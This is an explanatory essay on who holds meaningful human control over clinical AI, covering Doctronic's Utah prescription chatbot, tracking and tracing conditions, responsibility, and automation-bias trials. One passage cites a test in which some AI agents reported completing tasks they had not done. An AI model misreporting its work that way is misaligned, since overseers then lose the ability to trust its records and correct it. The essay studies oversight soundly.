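# Who Controls AI in Clinical Practice: Clinicians, Designers, Patients and the Division of Duties

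## Clinical AI, the people around it, and the demand for human control

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software used in patient care. Some systems read scans or predict which patients will get worse, while others draft notes, raise alarms, renew prescriptions or guide instruments during operations. Nearly everyone who writes guidelines for these systems asks that humans stay in control of them, but it is far less clear which humans should. Doctors, programmers, manufacturers, hospital managers and patients can all influence what a system does, at different times and by different means.

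The guidelines call for what is usually named meaningful human control, which means that people have real influence over what a system does, rather than only a formal role such as pressing "approve". An agent in control is a person or institution that exercises such control over a clinical AI system.

### From advice to action

Decision support systems are the most familiar type of clinical AI. They turn patient data into a diagnosis, prediction or recommendation for someone to consider. The three versions differ in how much of the work the clinician still does.

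In conventional decision support, the clinician supplies the data and gets an answer. A dermatologist photographs a mole, the software rates it as probably benign or probably malignant, and the dermatologist decides whether to remove it. Integrative decision support collects the data itself, shows the result to the clinician and writes it into the patient's electronic record. On a hospital ward, for example, software might gather pulse readings and laboratory results overnight, calculate each patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and file the score before the morning round. The doctor still chooses the treatment, but not the evidence that goes into the score. In fully automated decision support, no clinician takes part in the decision. A camera system in a pharmacy could photograph the retina of a customer with diabetes and issue a referral or an all-clear without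 an eye doctor looking at the picture.

In an ordinary robot-assisted prostate operation, the surgeon sits at a console and the instruments reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. More autonomous surgical robots can generate several plans for a step, such as a row of stitches, and the surgeon picks one and watches the robot carry it out.

AI agents carry out whole tasks. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal in a loop of observing information, choosing an action, using a tool, receiving feedback and revising its next step. A long or fluent answer does not make a chatbot an agent. Agents can range from those that only pick among approved clinical calculators to those that write orders, message patients or change treatment plans. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, another recent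 review, separates whether a system is an agent from how autonomous it is, and measures autonomy by the extent of human oversight.

One such agent, a chatbot on a website run by the company Doctronic, has renewed prescriptions for long-term conditions in Utah since January 2026. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes the process. The patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their prescriptions and medical history. The software then checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. If something needs more attention, it refers the patient to a doctor in Doctronic's telehealth service. The service covers about 190 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions,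 controlled substances and changes to a treatment plan.

The process is designed to involve less human review over time. According to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review each decision afterwards. After that, there is a monthly review until the contract ends. In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

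Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors work for Doctronic, but they disagreed with about one recommendation in eleven, so they were not simply approving every recommendation. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle said there were doctors in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work".

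### The people around a system

A clinical AI system involves many people. Designers design, develop or program it, often using records from earlier patients and the clinicians who treated them. A producer puts it on the market under its own name. Legislators and regulators decide what it may do. A deployer, usually a hospital or practice, puts it to use and decides who works with it, and insurers decide what they will pay for. The people at the bedside are the clinicians, a term that here covers all medical professionals, and the patient, often with relatives who help to decide.

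In Utah, one company, Doctronic, designs, produces and deploys the software and employs the doctors who check it. The state waived the laws that reserve prescribing to licensed professionals. A board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the program. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the launch from the news. In the spring, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to halt the program. The state's licensing division (DOPL) and AI office (OAIP) replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The federal Food and Drug Administration, which is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, said that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Patients supply much of the medical history on which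 prescription renewals depend, though most accounts present them only as the people the program serves.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

The demand for meaningful human control began with weapons. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns on weapons. Experts had already warned about the loss of human control over armed force. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), mentions a statement that one group made in Berlin in 2010.

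Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to British policy. The government had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but its Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and entirely legal under certain conditions. Since a human would have set the mission's parameters, one could say that a human still controlled it. Article 36 thought this clearly insufficient and asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Under this standard, the operator needs adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects, and has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

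Three years later, Article 36 (2016) reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without knowing what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. "Meaningful" control requires more than this. The organisation granted that it had not fixed how much more, and replied to critics that "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. It also extended accountability beyond the commander to the wider system that produces and maintains the technology. One of the concept's originators, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, adds that the control in question is a set of processes and rules, not physical control over the weapon. That reading also applies well to a hospital,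 where the person using the software may have had little say in how it works.

States have yet to agree on the threshold. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. The phrase is still used there, and it appears in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued during the talks.

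### Why medicine is a different case

Some researchers have studied human control over both weapons and medical robots. Tamburrini, for example, wrote *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* with Amoroso, and a 2019 paper on control over surgical robots with Fanny Ficuciello and others. But the concept of meaningful human control does not carry over unchanged from weapons to medicine, and Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) explain why in their literature review, *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*

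Many people share in a medical decision, often very unsure what will follow from it. Article 36 could attach human control to a single unit, the attack, because the laws of war already require human judgement there. A course of treatment has no such unit, since a family doctor refers, a radiologist reads the scan, a surgeon operates and a nurse notices that something is wrong, and software may have a part in each step.

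Medicine also differs from warfare in that delay can kill the patient, whereas a weapon that does not fire harms none of its targets. A slow human check is therefore itself dangerous. Ficuciello and colleagues accept that surgeons may have to give up meaningful control in some emergencies for the patient's benefit. Medicine already imposes many duties through its standards of evidence, decision-making procedures, liability rules and professional ethics, and any new form of control has to fit with these.

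Patients differ in what they want to decide for themselves and in how much human control they need. Hille and colleagues regard these individual preferences as fundamental in medicine in a way they are not in the weapons debate.

### Who the health literature puts in control

Hille and colleagues studied what people who write about health mean by "meaningful human control". They searched Google Scholar, PubMed, ScienceDirect, Scopus and Web of Science for texts that contained the phrase and a term for health, medicine or the clinic. The search covered texts up to 27 September 2021 and found 583 records. Removing duplicates, texts they could not obtain and texts in languages other than English or German left 398. They then dropped those that had no real connection with health or never used the phrase. A second search, of AI ethics guidelines collected by an earlier review, added a few texts,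 bringing the final set to 42.

The researchers marked every passage about meaningful human control in these 42 texts, 168 in all, and sorted them under nine headings. Three of the headings concern people: those who make control possible (enablers), those who exercise it (agents in control) and those who check whether it exists or existed (evaluators).

| Role | Most frequent mentions |
|---|---|
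| Enablers | Designers 19, legislative authorities 6, researchers 4 |
| Agents in control | Clinicians 25, patients 5, designers 4 |
| Evaluators | Executive authorities 2 |

Authors who say who should control clinical AI usually expect designers to make control possible and clinicians to exercise it. Patients are the second most commonly named group in control, far behind clinicians, and some texts mention them only alongside clinicians. Very few authors say who should do the checking.

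Under each of the nine headings, at least 103 of the 168 passages named nobody, and under some headings nearly all of them did. Even clinicians appear as agents in control in only about one passage in seven. The passages are also unevenly spread across the 42 texts. Twenty-eight texts have no more than two passages each, so the other 14 supply at least 112 of the 168, and one long paper can considerably change a count of four or five.

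The numbers are also old, because the search ended more than a year before the release of ChatGPT and more than four years before Doctronic's chatbot went live. The search required the exact phrase, so it missed work that describes the supervision of clinical software in other words. More seriously, the 25 mentions of clinicians are evidence of what authors take for granted, but only weak evidence of who has control. An author who writes that the clinician remains in control has stated an assumption or a wish, and nobody went to a ward to find out who could stop the software.

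The review team see a risk in such widespread loose use of the term "meaningful human control" (MHC). In *Outgrowing the infancy?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun call this risk "MHC-washing", after greenwashing. A company or hospital could apply the label to a product without considering what the control consists of or changing what it does in practice.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

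When passages gave a purpose for human control, the most common were agreement with ethical or legal norms (23 mentions) and the attribution of responsibility (22). Hille and colleagues counted accountability as part of responsibility, which is reasonable for sorting passages, but the words have different meanings. Responsibility means having a duty, or deserving blame for failing in it. Accountability means having to answer to someone. Liability means having to pay or accept punishment under the law.

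Blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list, illustrate the difference between responsibility, accountability and liability. Smith warns that they can become dangerous in a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer. Suppose the software recommends a renewal for such a patient, a company doctor approves it, and the patient bleeds. The doctor was responsible for checking the recommendation and deserves blame for missing the ulcer if it was evident from the patient's answers. The doctor is accountable to the licensing board, which can call for an explanation, and the company is accountable to the state's AI office, which can question it and to which it must already report monthly. Anyone a court orders to compensate the patient is liable.

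Blame, the duty to explain a decision, and legal liability can fall on different parties. If the patient had never mentioned the ulcer, the doctor might deserve no blame but still have to explain the decision. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if nobody did anything wrong.

On the standard view, clinicians can be morally responsible for an outcome only if they had meaningful control over the process that led to it. Hille and colleagues also found the reverse view, in which clinicians have a prior duty to make sure that such control exists. A surgeon might then be to blame for damage by an autonomous robot because they failed to supervise it properly, while a surgeon who can show careful supervision has a defence. Hille and colleagues point out that using a system can still be irresponsible even when people have meaningful control over it. For example, a hospital might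 give its doctors every means of stopping a program that it had no good reason to buy.

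## What makes someone an agent in control

To put doctors in control of a program, a hospital must give them a way to stop it, but that is only one of the requirements. The usual account of the others comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. The paper is mainly about weapons, but its two conditions, tracking and tracing, are meant for autonomous systems in general.

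### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of everyday moral responsibility. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise every reason to go out and help a person in the street but still be unable to do it, because their decision-making does not respond to reasons well enough. A brainwashed person's decisions may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements to decisions that people carry out through machines.

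A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and if people can demonstrate and verify that it does. This depends on how the system would have behaved if the reasons, or the facts that bear on them, had been different, not on how many layers of software lie between the people and the result. A system with a good record can therefore still fail the condition. One image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A program that reads chest X-rays could go wrong in the same way if it had learned to recognise the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients.

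The tracing condition links the system's behaviour to "a proper moral understanding" in at least one relevant person who designs the system or interacts with it. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand:

- (a) what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- (b) that other people may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, because of how the system affects the world and because of their own role.

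The same person has to meet both (a) and (b). A log of which doctor clicked "approve" does not satisfy the tracing condition, because it does not record what the doctor understood. Hille and colleagues noticed that health texts that cite this condition do not always mention the understanding it requires.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets the tracing condition even though everyone means well. Programmers know the limits of a weapon but do not feel responsible for its use, since that is the commanders' job. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen on a ward if the designers of a sepsis program know that it misses cases in patients whose medication slows the pulse, but assume that doctors will catch them. The doctors accept responsibility for treatment but believe the program works equally well for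 everyone. A patient can then die because nobody both knows the program's limits and feels responsible for acting on them.

### What a person needs

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a system, which can involve many people. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, the conditions need to hold for only some of them. A sepsis program could therefore be under meaningful human control because a team at the manufacturer is well informed, even if the doctor who receives its scores controls very little. Medical authors have supplied the further requirements that a particular person must meet to be an agent in control.

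Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, explain that the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude a "perfunctory validation of robotic actions". Surgeons need enough time and enough insight into the robot's plan to make an informed judgement, and they must be able to act on it. A 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande and two co-authors, as summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, lists four conditions for oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Clinicians can easily have authority without ability, or the reverse. For example, a junior doctor may know how to cancel an order but lack permission, while a consultant who has permission may not be able to find the button.

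Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, adds that clinicians must be able to alter, suspend or reverse both a decision and its consequences. Timing therefore matters. A doctor who opens a prescription renewal a week late can still cancel it, but the patient may have been bleeding for days. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on software that manages care over long periods, similarly argues that a nominal override is not effective control once timely correction is impossible.

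Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) would restrict control to clinicians. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, they argue that software can help to find out what is wrong with a patient and what doctors could do about it, but that what doctors should do for a particular patient is a moral question, which only a clinician has publicly promised to answer for the patient's good. Their five requirements for meaningful human control therefore include the primacy of clinical judgement and a ban on forced automation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions are much more permissive, since any person in the chain of design and use can satisfy them. The clinician's promise is a good reason for clinicians to have control, but it does not show that they have it or that nobody else does.

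Together, these requirements give a workable definition. Someone is an agent in control of a clinical AI system to the extent that its behavior depends on their moral reasons, they understand the system and their own responsibility for it, and they have the time, information and power to change the outcome while that is still possible. The definition needs the words "to the extent that" because different people may control different things, such as a single prescription or every copy of the software.

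### Enabling, exercising and evaluating control

Hille and colleagues compare enabling, exercising and evaluating control to planning, carrying out and assessing a policy. In their account, however, the stages of control form a loop, and what evaluators find should change how others enable and exercise control.

Institutions do much of the enabling. According to *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a 2026 paper on the legitimacy of clinical AI, institutions must specify who reviews AI-assisted decisions and when, what information reviewers have, what they may override and how they document the review. Without such rules, human review can satisfy the procedure but leave the software's influence almost unchanged.

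Evaluation depends on records, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) sets a high standard for them. They should show who controlled each part of a workflow, what evidence that person had and when they could have intervened. Records without this information are of little use to a regulator or a court. Evaluation also matters before anything goes wrong. Tracking must be demonstrable and verifiable, so a system fails this condition if nobody can check its responsiveness, even if it happens to behave well.

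The line between enabling and exercising control is less clear. Designers appear on both sides of it in the health literature, and there is a good argument for counting them among the agents in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time. A designer who sets the score at which a sepsis alarm goes off decides in advance, for thousands of patients, who will get a doctor's attention. It would be strange to say that the designer only enabled someone else to control this. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) go further in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that when an AI agent takes many small actions without asking, much of the human oversight has to happen before it starts, when someone sets the terms on which it will act.

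The distinction between enabling and exercising control still works if it applies to acts and not to professions. A designer who adds a button that lets doctors silence the alarm enables control, because the button lets someone else control the system. The same designer may also exercise control by setting the alarm threshold, which settles what the system will do. A hospital manager likewise enables control by giving doctors time to check the alarms, and exercises it by deciding which wards will have the program.

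### Four people

The definition gives mixed results for people who might appear to be in control, or to have nothing to do with it.

| Person | Does the system depend on their reasons? | Do they understand it and their responsibility? | Do they have time and information? | Can they change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who approves every output unread | No | Perhaps | Depends on the workload | Yes, but never does |
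| Programmer who left years ago | Only on those they had at the time | Perhaps, for the old version | No | No |
| Ward manager who can switch the tool off | For whether it runs, not for what it recommends | Depends on training and reports | For the ward, not for each patient | All or nothing |
| Patient who refuses its use | For their own care only | Often only in part | Varies | Only if there is an alternative |

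A doctor who approves every output unread has the formal power to reject any of them. But the doctor would approve a drug even if the patient had an excellent reason not to take it, so nothing the system does depends on the doctor's judgement. This doctor may well meet the tracing condition, which requires only that someone be in a position to understand. Whether they had control and failed to use it depends on their workload, because ten minutes for each case is enough time to exercise control and ten seconds is not. Such approval is not always due to laziness. Clinicians tend to accept a program's output uncritically when it agrees with their own first opinion, according to research that Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, warns against allocating responsibility by putting a human signature at the end of the process.

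The programmer who left the company is a harder case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count people in a system's "design history", and some of this programmer's choices may still determine who gets an alarm. But the software reflects the reasons the programmer had years ago. If they read today that the threshold is dangerous, nothing will change unless they persuade someone who still works there. The two philosophers also say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes, which rules out anyone who has lost access to the system. The programmer once exercised control and may still deserve blame for how they used it, but is no longer an agent in control.

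The ward manager has control over the deployment, which means being able to switch the tool off but not to make it treat one patient differently. How meaningful this control is depends mostly on what the manager knows. A manager who sees monthly figures on missed cases and false alarms can use the switch for good reasons, but one who hears only complaints about noise is guessing. Even for a well-informed manager, switching the tool off cannot help a patient it has already harmed.

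A patient who refuses the tool controls whether it plays a part in their own care, which may be what matters most to them, and needs no technical knowledge to do so. But they don't control how the tool works, and their refusal leaves it unchanged for the next patient. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* describes an imagined critic who overstates this control by arguing that it ultimately lies with the clinician or the patient, because the patient can always say no. Yu points out that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative, and a patient whose only other option is a six-month wait can hardly use it. Part (b) of the tracing condition also fits patients badly, since nobody would blame them for what a tool they refused does to others.

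### Whether control or responsibility comes first

The two views Hille and colleagues found in the literature seem circular when combined. On one view, clinicians are responsible only where they have control, while on the other, they must secure control because they are responsible.

The circle disappears once we distinguish between two responsibilities. People can be responsible for a patient's injury only if they had control over the treatment that caused it. The duty to make sure that such control exists requires control only over the arrangements for treatment, and people usually have to fulfil it before the treatment begins. A doctor on the committee that buys the software has some control over these arrangements, while a locum who arrives for one night has almost none.

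A drunk driver who causes an accident may be incapable of controlling the car at the time, but is still responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this case to explain tracing, then apply the idea to pilots. Airliners have systems that steer them away from other aircraft, and pilots rely on these systems in split-second emergencies. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. If they neglect this and the cockpit later prevents them from avoiding a collision, their responsibility traces back to the missed check. Pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so if the pilot is not at fault, responsibility may trace back to one of these people. Designers must not make the check impossible or unduly difficult.

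Suppose a hospital's software orders a drug automatically unless the doctor on duty cancels within thirty seconds. One night the alert arrives while the doctor is resuscitating someone else, and the drug harms the patient. If responsibility requires control, the doctor is not to blame for the injury, because they had no real chance to intervene. If people have a duty to make sure control exists, what the doctor did before that night matters. They deserve some blame if they had known for months that alerts came when nobody could read them and told no one. They deserve none if they had reported the problem or had started work that week, and attention should then shift to whoever set the thirty-second limit. The surgeon's defence of careful supervision works in the same way, and Ficuciello and colleagues note that it may shift the accusation to other people.

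The doctor may still owe the patient an explanation even if nobody was at fault, a duty Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum's co-author Maximilian Kiener replies that people who had no chance to stop a particular injury are still answerable for it if they had an earlier chance to take precautions against injuries of that type.

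This reply weakens the rule that responsibility requires control, but only for answerability, not for blame. It also makes those who introduced the thirty-second limit in the example more clearly answerable than the doctor, because they had a better opportunity to take precautions.

### The theoretical gap and the labelling gap

Meaningful human control is still open to interpretation in healthcare, though authors often treat it as a finished concept. Hille and colleagues call this the theoretical gap. Only 8 of the 42 texts they reviewed mentioned tracking and tracing, even though those that discussed conditions for control agreed that both were central. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the concept still has no universally accepted definition and describe it as more of a control philosophy than a specific theory people can act on.

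The definition of tracking requires the reasons to be human but does not settle whose reasons count. A program that sorts scans could respond to the hospital's reasons for getting through them quickly or to the patient's reasons for wanting a careful look. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. In their view, which reasons are relevant is a moral question whose answer varies with the setting. For example, they think a care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

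Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tried to make the condition more precise. As Baum and colleagues present his argument, a system should track the considerations that really count for or against an action, not just whatever motivates the user. But he saw that if such reasons hold for everyone, a system that tracks them is not following anyone in particular, so tracking no longer helps to identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons belong to roles. For instance, a researcher, as a member of an institution, has a duty to keep a manuscript confidential. Similarly, whoever prescribes in a clinic has a duty to look for drug interactions.

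Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, responded to the complaint of vagueness with four properties that engineers can work towards:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays within that domain.
- The people and the software have suitable and compatible representations of the situation.
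- Each person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the software does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

For the sepsis program, this would mean stating which patients it is for, showing doctors which readings produced a score, and not holding a nurse responsible for alarms that only a consultant may change. These instructions are useful, but someone must still decide which patients and whose interests the domain should include. A sharper definition could not settle that without taking sides in a dispute about values.

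Hille and colleagues describe a different problem, the labelling gap, which arises when people justify using a system by pointing out that it is under meaningful human control, without asking whether its use is right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The attack is a crime, but it is under meaningful human control because the weapon tracks the commander's reasons and its actions trace back to someone who fully understands them. A clinic director who tunes software to recommend profitable scans that patients do not need would be in control in the same sense.

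Labels can mislead even when nobody intends harm. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that a human in the loop in healthcare provides more symbolic reassurance than real protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the software properly. Such oversight is closer to "MHC-washing", which is claiming control without meeting its conditions, than to the control held by the commander and the clinic director, who do meet them.

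### Immediate and distant reasons

A system can also do what its user wants at every step and still defeat the user's larger purposes. Baum and colleagues discuss this using a distinction from earlier work by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Proximal (immediate) reasons concern a single action, such as braking now. Distal (distant) reasons are the plans, values and duties behind many actions, such as getting home safely. A self-driving car may brake and merge faultlessly but drive as if arriving quickly mattered more to its passenger than arriving safely.

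Their main example is an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them. The research leader cares a great deal about supervising students and would be appalled, but no single refusal reveals the problem. A clinic's booking agent could do similar harm by giving each free appointment to whoever confirms first. Each booking would be reasonable, but patients who are hard of hearing or have no smartphone would gradually stop seeing a doctor.

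Checking every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while occasional checks on overall patterns may come too late. Baum and colleagues therefore propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, which values should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand over to a human. Afterwards, the person compares the agent's record with the agenda, looks for patterns they would reject, and revises the agenda. The booking clinic might only then discover that it had never told the agent to reserve appointments for people who book by telephone.

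*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes a stricter handover. If the patient's condition changes materially, or the margin for correcting a mistake shrinks too far, the agent automatically loses some or all of its permissions until a human makes a new judgement. An alert alone would not be enough, because the agent could keep acting before anyone read it.

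One objection is that this paperwork creates an illusion of control. A hospital could file an agenda, hold its inspections on schedule and change nothing. Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal cannot prevent this, but argue that it makes the pretence easier to detect, because agendas must include reasons and inspectors must look at patterns over time. A second objection concerns luck, since two equally careful people may write equally sensible agendas, yet only one happens to have foreseen the case that goes wrong. The reply is that both must answer for what their agents do, and that the unlucky one may have a good excuse.

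The proposal also has practical limits. Inspection relies on records, and in one test of working agents cited by Baum and colleagues, some agents reported completing tasks when they had not. Reading the records and revising the agenda also take time, which clinicians often lack. The paper's account of responsibility covers a single person in charge of one or more agents, but does not yet cover several people sharing oversight or an institution in charge, and most hospitals would need both. Where agents cannot yet meet the requirements in high-risk work, Baum and colleagues would postpone using them rather than lower the standard.

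## Clinicians as the final decision-makers

Most people who ask for human control of clinical AI have the clinician in mind. They seldom spell out why, but the reasoning seems to run as follows:

1. Someone must judge what is right for each individual patient, and software cannot.
2. The clinician knows the patient.
3. The clinician has the training to recognise a wrong output.
4. The clinician has the time and the standing to override it.
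5. Therefore, the clinician is in control.

Step 1 is largely a moral claim. Steps 2 to 4 are factual claims, and researchers have published a good deal of evidence on them since 2025.

### Practical wisdom

Omeljančiuk and colleagues defend step 1 with the idea of phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what to do in a particular situation that no rule fully covers. Suppose a program correctly predicts that chemotherapy would give an elderly woman about four more months, much of it in hospital. The prediction doesn't settle whether she should have the treatment, because that depends on what she wants the time for.

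On their account, the clinician has three responsibilities towards the patient: to apply general knowledge to her case, to respond to her as someone who is suffering, and to work out what ought to be done. They argue that software can bear none of these responsibilities because it does not understand moral norms, act consciously or take responsibility. They do not deny that the software may be very accurate. Where evidence shows that a tool reduces errors, they think a clinician who declines to use it without justification is failing professionally.

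The argument is persuasive for chemotherapy but weaker for a blood-pressure tablet that a patient has taken for years and wants to keep taking, where the main question is whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe. The woman with cancer also knows better than any doctor how she wants to spend her remaining months. Practical wisdom is therefore a better argument for having a human decide than for having the clinician decide alone.

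### The pilot in command

Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), a group of clinicians and aviation experts, suggest in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that doctors treat AI as a "digital copilot". The clinician remains the pilot in command, accountable for the overall judgement, while the software contributes consistency and precision.

Aviation also shows how this can go wrong. Automation made flying safer, but some younger pilots came to depend on it so heavily that they lacked the skill and confidence to fly manually. A senior pilot called them "children of the magenta line", after the computer-generated line on their displays. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the automatic throttle to control their speed and did not realise they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed at San Francisco.

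Pilots now work under rules that have few equivalents in medicine. If they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they must reduce it step by step or switch it off. They may not use an automatic landing system in crosswinds above its certified limit, whereas a language model can give a confident answer to a question far beyond its competence. The European Union requires pilots to complete 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that governance is more fragmented in healthcare than in aviation. A pilot also flies one aircraft at a time, while a doctor may have to approve outputs for dozens of patients in an hour. Hospitals would therefore have to create the position of "pilot in command", not just give doctors the title.

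### Knowing the patient

Researchers at Dartmouth built a tool that compares AI-drafted replies to patients' messages with clinicians' replies. They analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, concluded that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing.

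This supports step 2 when the patient's own doctor checks the draft. But a doctor employed by a company to check prescription renewals may never have met the patient, and knows only what the software has collected. A doctor's advantage over the software can also shrink as the software gets access to more of the record. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a program that checks drafted replies for errors. The program's verdicts matched physicians' much more often when it could retrieve relevant local context. The doctor's remaining advantage is knowing what never reached the record, such as a patient's hesitation when asked whether they take their tablets.

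### Spotting a wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and following advice that is wrong. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result.

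*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, conducted between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

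That figure is an average over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the three flawed ones, and the loss on those was about 28 points. Participants did not have to take the advice. About 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals in which it was worse, with wrong recommendations pushing accuracy well below the baseline.

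Doctors still use their own judgment when they see an AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The physicians answered questions alone, then saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

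The physicians were much worse at rejecting a bad answer if it seemed well supported. When their initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the harder questions may also have had more convincing sources. Still, careful reviewers check sources, and doing so did not protect these physicians when a source misled them.

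Experience helps clinicians catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
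|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A system in real use would probably make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, which is better for patients but gives doctors less reason to stay alert.

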